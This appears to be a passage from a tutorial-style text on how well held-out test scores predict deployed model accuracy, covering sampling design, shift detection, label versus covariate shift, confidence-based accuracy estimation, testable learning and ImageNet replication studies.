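Meng could estimate the correlation for the 2016 survey because the true vote shares were public after the election. He suggests using such estimates as a starting point for later surveys, since people's habits in answering may persist. A developer with reliable deployment results for an earlier model could do something similar, but would have to assume that the new test set has the same relation to the new model's errors as the old test set had to the old model's errors.

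### Choosing the items by lot

Random sampling controls the correlation without anyone having to measure it. In *simple random sampling*, every set of $n$ uses on the list has the same chance of becoming the test set. Meng shows that $\rho$ then averages zero and $\rho^2$ averages $1/(N-1)$. For 10 million uses, the typical size of $\rho$ is therefore about 0.0003. The identity then gives an error of $0.0003 \times 31.6 \times 0.3$, or about 0.3 points, which is the usual standard error. The correlation of 0.005 was about 16 times what a random draw would typically produce.

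The draw works because it has no connection with the model's mistakes. The evaluator doesn't need to know which images are hard, and the same draw works as well for another model with different weaknesses. It also avoids the difficulty of testing for i.i.d. data. The uses on the list may cluster by patient and drift from month to month, but drawing from the list with replacement makes the test items i.i.d. Hoeffding's margin then applies to the error rate on the whole list. Statisticians call this justification *design-based* because it relies on how the sample was drawn and needs no theory of where the population came from.

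The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the evaluator knows them and none is zero. Suppose one X-ray in ten on the list comes from a portable scanner, and the evaluator draws 5,000 portable images and 5,000 ordinary ones to get a good estimate for each. If the model is right on 40% of the portable images and 90% of the others, its unweighted accuracy on the test set is 65%. Weighting each image by the inverse of its chance of selection restores the proportions on the list and gives 85%.

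When the data were not drawn by random sampling, the evaluator has to guess these chances. Meng finds that weighting often still reduces the error, but he thinks it is unlikely to bring the correlation as low as a random draw would. Kawano and colleagues add that the labelled data cannot be used to check the assumptions behind the guesses.

### Exams, web pages and volunteers

Most test sets are *convenience samples*, made from whatever data the developer could get. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) examine what researchers assume when they treat such data as random samples. They write about criminology, where records of police violence might exist only for suspects who needed medical attention.

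Their main example is a researcher who asks the women in a shelter for abused spouses whether they want restraining orders. If the researcher treats these women as the whole population, the percentage who do is correct and useful for planning help for them, but it supports no conclusion about future residents or other shelters. The researcher may instead treat the women as a random sample of everybody who stayed in the area's shelters over the past year. This population exists, but nobody drew a random sample from it, and there are good reasons to doubt that these women resemble one. For example, shelters have different admissions policies, and family violence peaks at Christmas.

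A more ambitious researcher might generalise to all the residents whom the same social processes could have produced. Berk and Freedman object that both this population and any inferences to it are "imaginary", because the population is defined circularly, only as the one from which the sample would be a random sample.

The same objection applies to many claims about benchmarks. A score of 90% describes performance on the benchmark's own questions, while a claim about "questions like these" usually concerns a population that nobody has defined. NIST's generalized accuracy treats benchmark items as a sample from a *superpopulation*, a larger set of possible items. Its wider confidence intervals account for chance in random sampling, but most benchmarks' items were not randomly sampled from such a set.

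*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 38% took items from human exams and other existing sources, and 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Only 17% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7% used it for all of them. Reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate, but random sampling is clearly the exception. In most cases where it was used, the samples need not have come from deployment. In one of the review's examples, the developers sampled informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and tested how well models rewrote them in academic prose. This can make a test representative of passages on Semantic Scholar, but not necessarily of the passages users will bring.

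Exams can also be unrepresentative because they were written for people. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on AIME is a poor guide to problems with larger numbers. A test built from a web forum may leave out the questions that stumped everyone, because they have no reliable answers. Volunteers who write questions for a chatbot probably know more about chatbots than its average user. The bias can also make a model look worse than it is, for instance if the volunteers enjoy tripping it up.

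A convenience sample can still be representative. If a flood destroys half of a hospital's X-rays, the surviving half may be about as good as a random half. An evaluator could believe this because water ruins X-rays regardless of diagnosis, but not after learning that the hospital kept all the portable-scanner images in the basement. Berk and Freedman ask researchers for this kind of knowledge of how the data arose. They also recommend repeating a study with new data instead of relying on splits of the old data.

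### What sampling cannot cover

Random sampling requires a list of the cases to draw from, which statisticians call a *sampling frame*. Future cases are not on it, so their chance of selection is zero. Suppose the model errs on 10% of this year's 5 million uses and will err on 20% of next year's 5 million. A correctly drawn random sample of this year's uses will show an error rate of about 10%, but the rate over both years will be 15%. Höltgen and Williamson point out that a population covering both the test data and the deployment data must include past and future cases, and that past cases will not occur again.

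Kawano and colleagues correctly say that design-based estimates stay meaningful under distribution shift, since they concern a fixed population. But the shift is still a problem for anyone who wants to apply such an estimate to a different population.

Pollsters face a milder form of this problem. Before an election they can sample eligible voters, but they don't yet know which of them will vote. A developer about to release a new system doesn't even have a list of possible uses, because people discover what to do with a system partly by trying it. Logs from an earlier system can provide a list, but they record what people did with that system, and people may use the new one differently.

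Even a list of past cases may have gaps. Meng describes US unemployment insurance records that cover more than 90% of the workforce but exclude all federal employers. A company's logs may leave out customers who asked it not to store their data. As with the portable scanner, drawing more items from the list doesn't reduce the error these gaps cause.

Even a random draw from a complete list can produce an unrepresentative test set if some labels are missing. Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 X-rays at random but can confirm the diagnosis for only 60% of them, because the other patients never came back. If the model errs on 6% of the confirmed cases and 16% of the others, its true error rate is 10%, but the evaluator will measure 6%.

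A record of the sampling can help with some of these problems. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks benchmark developers to disclose their data sources and collection dates, and to describe and justify how they selected the problems. It also asks developers who did not use probability sampling to discuss how far their conclusions generalise. These records are part of the evaluation and contain information that the test items lack. For example, the same 10,000 X-rays could have been drawn at random or hand-picked by a salesman. The images, labels and score would be identical, so only the record would show how the X-rays were chosen.

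The evaluator must still be able to trust the record. A developer can make part of it checkable by publishing the list first and then taking the starting number for the computer's random draw from a public lottery. Anyone can then repeat the draw and see whether it produces the same test items. Repeating the draw will not show whether the list was complete, so somebody also has to compare the list with the hospital's own admissions.

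## What can unlabelled deployment inputs reveal?

A hospital that has installed the X-ray reader might have 10,000 new images within weeks, but many of the diagnoses take months to confirm. The evaluator can compare these images with the test images to find out whether the inputs have changed. To estimate the model's accuracy on the new images without confirmed diagnoses, the evaluator must also assume something about how the right answers depend on the inputs.

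### Comparing two sets of inputs

A *two-sample test* is a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The simplest ones compare a single number per item, such as the average brightness of an X-ray. For every brightness $z$, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of test and deployment images darker than $z$. Its statistic is the largest gap between them.

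Suppose the evaluator has 500 images of each kind and the largest gap is 0.11. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the evaluator can pool the 1,000 images, then repeatedly deal them at random into two piles of 500 and measure the gap again. Only about 5 random deals in 1,000 give a gap this large, so the p-value is about 0.005 and the test raises an alarm at the 5% level. This procedure assumes the pooled images are exchangeable. If there are ten images per patient, the evaluator should deal out whole patients, or the test will raise too many false alarms.

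Even a small MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so testing each pixel separately at the 5% level would raise about 39 false alarms on average. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a pixel counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.000064. Testing pixel by pixel also misses any change in the relationships between pixels.

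A *kernel distance* compares whole images. A kernel $\kappa(x, x')$ is a measure of similarity, close to 1 for nearly identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) combines three averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}_{\text{test, test}} + \overline{\kappa}_{\text{dep, dep}} - 2\,\overline{\kappa}_{\text{test, dep}}.$$

The statistic adds the average similarity of two test images to that of two deployment images, then subtracts twice the average similarity of one image from each set. If both sets come from the same distribution, the averages differ only by chance and the total is close to zero. Suppose that two X-rays from the same type of scanner have a similarity of 0.8 and two from different types have 0.2. All test images come from one type, but one deployment image in ten comes from a portable scanner that the test set lacks. The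 total is then $0.8 + 0.692 - 2 \times 0.74 = 0.012$. If every deployment image came from a portable scanner, it would be 1.2. The total grows with the square of the affected share, so a shift that affects few cases is hard to detect. As before, randomly dealing the pooled images into two sets shows how large a total chance alone would produce.

The evaluator can also train a *domain classifier*, a model that tells test images from deployment images. It is trained on half of each set and scored on the other half. If there is nothing to learn, it will be right about half of the time. In the portable-scanner example, the best classifier labels every portable image "deployment" and everything else "test". This is right for all the test images and a tenth of the deployment images, or 55% overall. With 10,000 held-out images, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is 0.5 percentage points,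 so 55% is ten standard deviations above chance. With 100 held-out images, it is only one standard deviation above chance, and the evaluator would usually miss the new scanner. A person can also look at the images the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment to see what has changed.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many versions of these methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects. They altered the held-out images by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, or by removing some images of one class. They then counted how often each method detected a shift at the 5% level, given between 10 and 10,000 altered images. Most versions first reduced each image to a few numbers. The best version overall used the confidence that a classifier trained on the original images assigned to each of the ten classes.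 It compared the original and altered images on each class separately, with the Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 altered images and 79% from 10,000. The domain classifier detected 21% and 67%.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of shift. For the best method, the detection rates included:

| Alteration | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
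| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Some of one class missing | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight rotation, movement and enlargement | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Strong rotation, movement and enlargement | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Only zeros left, some of them also rotated, moved and enlarged | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are old results on small images, and Rabanser and colleagues left text for future work, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to current systems. They also acknowledge that compression in general can miss shifts, because many different images compress to the same few numbers. It is easy to invent a shift that changes the images but not the numbers, though they guess that such shifts are very rare unless someone causes them deliberately.

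### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

If a two-sample test raises no alarm, the inputs may still have changed. In the experiments above, the best method missed slight noise nine times out of ten, even with 10,000 images. What an evaluator really wants is an upper limit on the size of the change, and a domain classifier nearly provides one. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs. Given equally many images of each kind, the best possible domain classifier has an accuracy of one half plus half this distance, so 55% corresponds to a distance of 0.10. If $P(y \mid x)$ has not changed, the distance limits the damage, because the model's accuracy cannot have changed by more than 10 points. (In the example it fell by five.)

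The trained domain classifier may not be the best possible one. Apart from sampling error, its accuracy shows only that the distance between the distributions is *at least* a certain size, and a better classifier might find a larger one. If accuracy stays at 50%, the distributions may be the same, or the classifier may have been too simple or had too few images to learn from. Collecting more data is not always practical. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

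Detecting a shift is also a poor way to tell whether it will harm a classifier's performance. Rabanser and colleagues tried COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, using one half of the turn as the original data and the other half as the new data. Their tests correctly detected the shift, but the classifier did just as well on the new angles. They even found a shift between MNIST's training and test images, although that split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right ($p = 2.7 \times 10^{-10}$), and this shift also appeared to be harmless.

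With enough data, a statistical test will detect nearly any difference between test and deployment inputs. Suppose the total variation distance between the two input distributions is only 0.002. The best domain classifier is then right 50.1% of the time, which on two million held-out images is almost three standard deviations above chance. A test would usually detect this shift, but if $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, the shift can change the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

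Rabanser and colleagues suggest telling harmful shifts from harmless ones by having someone label the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment, then scoring the model on those images. In their experiments, this worked with labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. Because the method needs some labels, it goes beyond what the inputs alone can show.

### One set of inputs, two accuracies

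Suppose an X-ray classifier detects only whether an image is clear or has a shadow. In the test set, half of the patients are healthy and half have the disease. The image is clear for 90% of the healthy patients and 30% of the diseased ones, so 60% of all images are clear. The classifier labels clear images "healthy" and images with a shadow "diseased". It is right for 90% of the healthy patients and 70% of the diseased ones, or 80% overall.

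In deployment, only 36% of the images are clear. The evaluator has so many deployment images that this figure is practically exact. What is the reader's accuracy in deployment?

One possible explanation is that the staff have started to glance at the images and send the reader more of the shadowed ones. This is covariate shift, since a given image means the same as before. In the test set, 75% of the clear images belonged to healthy patients and 87.5% of the shadowed ones to diseased patients, so the accuracy is now

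$$0.36 \times 0.75 + 0.64 \times 0.875 = 0.83.$$

Another possible explanation is an outbreak. This is label shift, since the disease produces the same images as before but more patients have it. If $q$ is the share of healthy patients, the share of clear images is $0.9q + 0.3(1-q)$, and this equals 0.36 only if $q = 0.1$. The accuracy is then

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.72.$$

The same unlabelled images could come from covariate shift or label shift, and the model's accuracy has risen by three points in one case and fallen by eight in the other. Ten times as many images would not show which shift occurred. Calling the radiology department might, and a few dozen diagnoses would, because 65% of patients have the disease under covariate shift and 90% under label shift. If the evaluator assumes neither kind of shift, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

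Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the evaluator knows the full source distribution $p_s(x, y)$, from which the test data come, and the full distribution $p_t(x)$ of deployment inputs. Without further assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, uniquely determines $p_t(y \mid x)$.

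If there is only one possibility, the evaluator can use it to compute the accuracy of any classifier. Suppose instead that there are two, which disagree about the probability of label 1 on some inputs. A classifier that answers 0 wherever the first possibility makes label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever the first makes it less likely, has a higher error rate under the first possibility than under the second. The evaluator cannot tell which possibility is true, and so cannot determine this classifier's accuracy. Another classifier's accuracy could happen to be the same under both, but the evaluator would have to know something about how that classifier's errors are distributed to count on this.

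Every method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, stated or not. Under covariate shift, the correct weight for each test item is $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which in the example is 0.6 for clear images and 1.6 for shadowed ones. Under label shift, it is $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, which is 0.2 for healthy patients and 1.8 for diseased ones. Using either set of weights under the other kind of shift gives an accuracy estimate that looks reliable but is wrong.

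The inputs can sometimes rule out an explanation. Under label shift, the share of clear images must be between 30% and 90%, so a share of 20% would show that something other than an outbreak was happening. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because it is compatible with any mixture of the familiar images.

Concept shift can be undetectable from the inputs alone. Suppose 60% of the deployment images are still clear, but a new strain of the disease often casts no shadow, and other illnesses now cast shadows instead. Only half of the patients with clear images are now healthy. If 87.5% of the patients with shadows still have the disease, the accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.875$, or 65%. The distribution of the images is unchanged, so no test on the images alone can detect the shift.

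### Which assumptions are enough?

Developers would often like to use the new inputs to improve the model as well as to assess it. In *domain adaptation*, a learning algorithm receives labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution, and has to produce a classifier for the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that people make to justify this:

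- **Covariate shift.** $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both distributions.
- **Similar inputs.** The two input distributions are close, as measured by a distance $d$ that considers only those sets of inputs on which two classifiers in the algorithm's repertoire could disagree.
- **A good common classifier.** Some classifier in the repertoire does well on both distributions, so that $\lambda$, the smallest possible sum of its two error rates, is small.

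If the inputs are similar and there is a good common classifier, every classifier in the repertoire has similar error rates on the source and the target, differing by at most $\lambda + d$. An evaluator with a finished model could then add $\lambda + d$ to its error rate on the test set to get an upper limit on its error rate in deployment. The evaluator can estimate $d$ from unlabelled inputs, but $\lambda$ involves the error rate in deployment, which takes labels to measure. This is a common problem with such results. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists about two dozen groups of error bounds and marks most of them as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

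Covariate shift is the most popular of the three assumptions, but it cannot replace either of the others. Similar inputs and covariate shift are not enough even together. Suppose there is a row of closely spaced points on a line. All the source data lie on the odd-numbered points and have label 0, and all the target data lie on the even-numbered points and have label 1. The repertoire consists of thresholds, which give one label to everything left of some point and the other label to everything right of it. Any interval contains almost the same share of both distributions, so $d$ is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both distributions and so none has two different labels. Yet the best threshold for the source data is wrong about nearly all of the target data.

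A better algorithm would not solve this problem, because it receives the same data whether the labels on the even-numbered points are all 1 or all 0. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them the classifier is wrong at least half of the time.

Ben-David and colleagues argue that real data resemble this contrived-looking example in one respect. No two X-rays are identical pixel for pixel, so the same input almost never occurs in both samples, and any labels are then consistent with covariate shift. The covariate shift assumption becomes useful only if we also assume that similar images have similar labels, and someone has to decide what counts as similar.

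Another pair of examples shows that reweighting the source data to look like the target data can either reduce or increase error. The source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have label 1, except in a band near the top, where they have label 0. The target inputs all lie in the thin sliver above the band. A threshold fitted to the source data predicts 0 from the bottom of the band upwards, since this misclassifies only the source inputs in the sliver. A threshold fitted to the reweighted data predicts 1 in the sliver, matching the source labels there. If the target labels are also 1, reweighting reduces the error rate from 100% to practically zero. If they are 0, reweighting raises it from zero to practically 100%. The unlabelled target inputs are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether reweighting will help.

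Developers can also train a model so that its internal features have the same distribution on both sets of inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the feature distributions match and the source error is small, but the classifier fails on the target. Such training also makes a two-sample test on those features nearly useless, because it removes the differences the test would detect.

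Unlabelled inputs can still be useful despite these results. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that under covariate shift, even with strong additional assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from the target, and the number of labelled examples needed stays about the same as in ordinary learning.

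### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Having proved that no method can work for every shift, Garg and colleagues propose one that works for many of those that people have tried. Most classifiers attach a degree of confidence to each answer. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) turns this into a score $s(x)$, which is higher when the model is more confident, and looks for a threshold $t$ such that

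$$\Pr_{\text{test}}\big(s(x) < t\big) = \Pr_{\text{test}}\big(\text{the model errs}\big).$$

Its estimate of the error rate in deployment is the share of new inputs below the same threshold:

$$\widehat{R}_{\text{dep}} = \Pr_{\text{dep}}\big(s(x) < t\big).$$

If the X-ray reader gets 1,000 of 10,000 test images wrong, $t$ is the score that 1,000 of the test images fall below. If 15% of the deployment images score below $t$, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

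ATC can be accurate even if the model classifies some images below the threshold correctly. If 600 of the 1,000 images below it are errors and 400 are correct, there must also be 400 errors above it, and the two groups of 400 cancel. ATC assumes that these two counts remain equal to each other after the shift, and its estimate is accurate in deployment exactly when they do.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets with many kinds of shift, and reported that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. For natural shifts in ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, the estimates from its better version differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 points on average, compared with about 6 points for the other methods. ATC did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as new breeds of dog. On one such dataset its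 error was 11 points, compared with 24 for the next best method, and on another its error was 18 points.

The choice of method can matter a lot. One rival trains two models that differ only in their random starting conditions and uses how often they disagree as its estimate of the error rate. On natural shifts in CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than the other older methods, with estimates off by an average of 4.8 points. On Amazon reviews, it was off by 17.9 points, while the others were off by about 2.3. An evaluator without deployment labels would not have known which of these situations applied.

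Another rival method estimates accuracy by averaging the model's confidence over the new inputs. Suppose the crude X-ray reader's confidence matches its accuracy on the test set, at 75% for clear images and 87.5% for shadowed ones. Its average confidence over the deployment images is then 83%, which is exactly right if the staff are selecting images but 11 points too high if there is an outbreak.

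ATC must fail wherever the model is confident and wrong. Suppose again that one deployment image in ten comes from a portable scanner, and that the model is right on only 40% of these but confident about all of them. If 10% of the ordinary images and none of the portable ones fall below the confidence threshold, ATC estimates an error rate of 9%, while the true rate is 15%. Under concept shift with unchanged inputs, ATC returns the old score, as any method based on the inputs must. ATC's good record is evidence about shifts like the ones in the experiments, but an evaluator still has to judge whether the shift at hand is like them.

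### Learners that may refuse

A learning algorithm can offer a stronger guarantee if it is allowed to leave some inputs unclassified. In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed such a model, now known as *PQ learning*. As *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) defines it, the algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and produces a classifier and a *selector*, which accepts or rejects each input. With high probability, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of deployment inputs are both accepted and misclassified. The selector must also reject few inputs from the training distribution, because otherwise it could meet this bound by rejecting everything.

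A hospital could send the rejected images to a radiologist, but the guarantee does not limit how many there will be. A selector that rejects 1% of the training distribution rejects at most 11% of deployment inputs if the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.10, but it may reject all of them if every image comes from a new kind of scanner. The guarantee also assumes that a single rule, from a class known in advance, gives the right labels in both training and deployment, which excludes concept shift. Klivans and colleagues add that the known methods for PQ learning depend on solving problems that probably take far too long even for simple classes of rules.

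Klivans and colleagues therefore propose an easier task, *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which the algorithm accepts or rejects the deployment distribution as a whole. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Soundness.** With probability at least $1 - \delta$, if the algorithm accepts, the classifier it produces has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the deployment distribution.
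- **Completeness.** If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The deployment inputs may have any distribution, which is unusual and valuable. However, a single rule from a known class must label both the training and deployment inputs, and the training inputs must have a known, convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. The certificate also covers only the classifier that the algorithm produces, so a hospital could not use it to check an X-ray reader that it had bought.

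One of their methods compares *moments*, which are averages of products of up to $k$ features. If any moment of the deployment inputs is too far from its value under the training distribution, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. This works for rules that lie between two degree-$k$ polynomials whose values are close on average under the training distribution, because matching moments keep the polynomials close in deployment too.

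Another method works for rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary through the origin. The training data determine the boundary only approximately, but the boundaries that remain possible disagree only in a thin wedge. The algorithm counts how many deployment inputs fall inside the wedge and accepts if there are few. Even large shifts among inputs far from the boundary don't cause an alarm, because every possible boundary gives those inputs the same label. When the concern is errors, this method is a better detector than an ordinary two-sample test because it looks for changes only where they could cause harm.

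The assumption about a single correct rule is the weak point. Klivans and colleagues also treat the case in which no rule in the class fits both sets perfectly. The error guarantee then becomes a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is again the smallest sum of the two error rates. They prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of this size. Suppose that every label flips between training and deployment while the inputs stay the same. Completeness requires the algorithm to accept, since the inputs match. The guarantee still holds, but $\lambda$ is now 1, because every rule that is right about an input in training is wrong about it in deployment. The guarantee therefore allows an error rate of 100%, and the evaluator cannot detect the flip from the algorithm's data.

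Learning with this certificate also takes longer. For convex regions in $d$ dimensions, ordinary learning takes roughly $2^{\sqrt{d}}$ time, while Klivans and colleagues prove that learning with the certificate takes time exponential in $d$.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some neural networks and to predicting quantities instead of classes, with efficient algorithms that still require no assumption about the deployment inputs. Completeness allows an algorithm to reject after even the slightest shift, which would be inconvenient in practice. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies *tolerant* learners, which must also accept small shifts. Their error guarantee includes a term that grows with the size of the shift they must tolerate.

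*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects these learners to two-sample testing. The evaluator gives the learner training inputs that all carry the same label. If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, the learner rejects with probability at most 1%, so a rejection is good evidence that the distributions differ. If it accepts, every rule in its class has nearly the same average on both sets of inputs, but the distributions may still differ in ways that no rule in the class can detect.

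### When the relevant variable is missing

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator has the complete inputs, which is often untrue for language models. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will find an answer helpful. Professional editors rated the answers in the test set, but the deployment users are teenagers. The texts could be identical in both sets while the ratings differ. This is concept shift if the input is only the text, but covariate shift if the input also includes the reader, because a given reader still likes the same answers. The evaluator could correct for the covariate shift by reweighting if someone had recorded who the readers were.

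In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study how wrong an estimate can be when such variables are missing. A variable may be missing because it lies outside the text, like the reader's age. It may also be in the text, where a person could see it, but get lost when the model converts the text into a list of numbers. The usual corrections adjust only for what is in that list, so their estimates can be too optimistic.

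Lin and colleagues assume that covariate shift would hold if one had all the variables, and that every combination of text and missing variables that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in the original data. Under these assumptions, the bias of the corrected estimate is at most

$$\rho \, C_Y \, C_D \, \sigma \, \nu.$$

The evaluator can estimate $\sigma$, which measures how much the model's losses vary around the values predicted from the list of numbers, and $\nu$, which measures how uneven the weights are. The other three factors describe the missing variables. $C_Y$ measures how much of the remaining variation in the losses they would explain, $C_D$ measures how much they would change the weights, and $\rho$ measures how strongly these two effects are correlated.

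Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, with $\sigma = 0.4$ and $\nu = 1.5$. If the missing variables would explain 9% of the remaining variation and would raise the average squared weight by 9%, then $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are both 0.3. With $\rho$ at its maximum of 1, the estimated error rate could be off by 5.4 percentage points. If both percentages were 36%, it could be off by 21.6 percentage points.

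The data cannot identify $C_Y$, $C_D$ or $\rho$. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with the recorded variables, for example by checking how much worse the estimate would be if one of those were missing too. This seems a sensible way to organise guesses and makes the evaluator state them openly, but the resulting worst case relies on the assumption that the missing variables matter no more than the recorded ones. When deployment labels are available, Lin and colleagues can also work backwards from the model's true performance to see how strong the missing variables would have to be to explain it.

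## How well have held-out scores predicted performance on new data?

Researchers who have labels for new data can score a model on it and see how far off the held-out score was. An early surprise came from a handwriting-recognition competition at NIST. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) recount in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that census workers wrote the training data and high-school students wrote the official test data. Systems with error rates below 1% on held-out writing by the census workers did much worse on the students' writing.

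The computer scientist Yann LeCun later built MNIST from the same material. He put writing from both groups into the training and test sets, but no writer appeared in both sets. This made the MNIST score a fair guide to performance on new writers from those two groups. A post office would still have needed to check whether its customers write like census workers and high-school students before relying on that score.

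### Rebuilding a test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid any such difference by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could to make new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under much the same instructions. They then used both the old and new images to score models from a decade of research.

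Every model did worse on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress.

There are three possible causes. Chance is not a plausible one, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point. Another is that researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for years, which breaks the condition that the test data play no part in shaping the model. If this were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had the most tuning behind them. In fact they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was approximately

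$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7\%,$$

so each point gained on the old images was worth about 1.7 points on the new ones. For ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Recht and colleagues admit that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this pattern would not reveal.

That leaves a difference in distribution, which they consider the most likely cause. To see how small a difference would be enough, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test set that differ only in the *selection frequency* of their images. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class.

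| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from the same pool of photographs, and Recht and colleagues checked the labels by hand. An evaluator could have defended any of them as a reasonable replication of ImageNet, but the same models would have scored 14 points higher on one than on another.

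Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found that much of the drop came from the matching itself (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). A handful of workers gives only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency, so two sets of images can match on the estimates and still differ. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for this bias, they could explain all but $3.6 \pm 1.5$ points of an 11.7-point drop. This suggests that the models generalized better than the drop implied, but also that careful matching can fail to reproduce a distribution. Recht and colleagues had good documentation and access to the original source, and still produced a difference worth about eight points. They noticed the drop because they had labels for the new images.

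### Accuracy on a line

The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of how this could happen. Suppose that each image has a difficulty, and that difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A model with skill $s$ gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

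$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides shows that $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is a linear function of skill. This is true for the old test set and for the new one, so the two accuracies also lie on a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{old}}) + v.$$

The numbers $u$ and $v$ depend on how hard the two sets of images are, but not on the model. If $u = 1$ and $v = -0.4$, for example, a model with an old accuracy of 90% falls to 81%, and one with 60% falls to 44%. The ranking stays the same, and the better model loses fewer points. This assumes that the same images are hard for every model. If portable-scanner images are hard for one X-ray model and easy for another, the models' accuracies might not lie on one line.

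Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of shift. They report that the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the new accuracies (after applying $\Phi^{-1}$) for the rebuilt ImageNet test set ($R^2 = 0.996$), and 99.0% for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog ($R^2 = 0.990$).

Shifts from real applications gave more mixed results. Miller and colleagues took three of them from WILDS, a benchmark of such shifts:

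- **Satellite images.** The old images date from 2002 to 2013 and the new ones from 2016 to 2018, and the accuracy is that for the worst region of the world. $R^2$ was 0.984.
- **Wildlife photographs.** The new images come from automatic cameras in other places. Models that had first trained on ImageNet followed one line, with an $R^2$ of 0.881. Models without that training followed a different line, with an $R^2$ of only 0.536.
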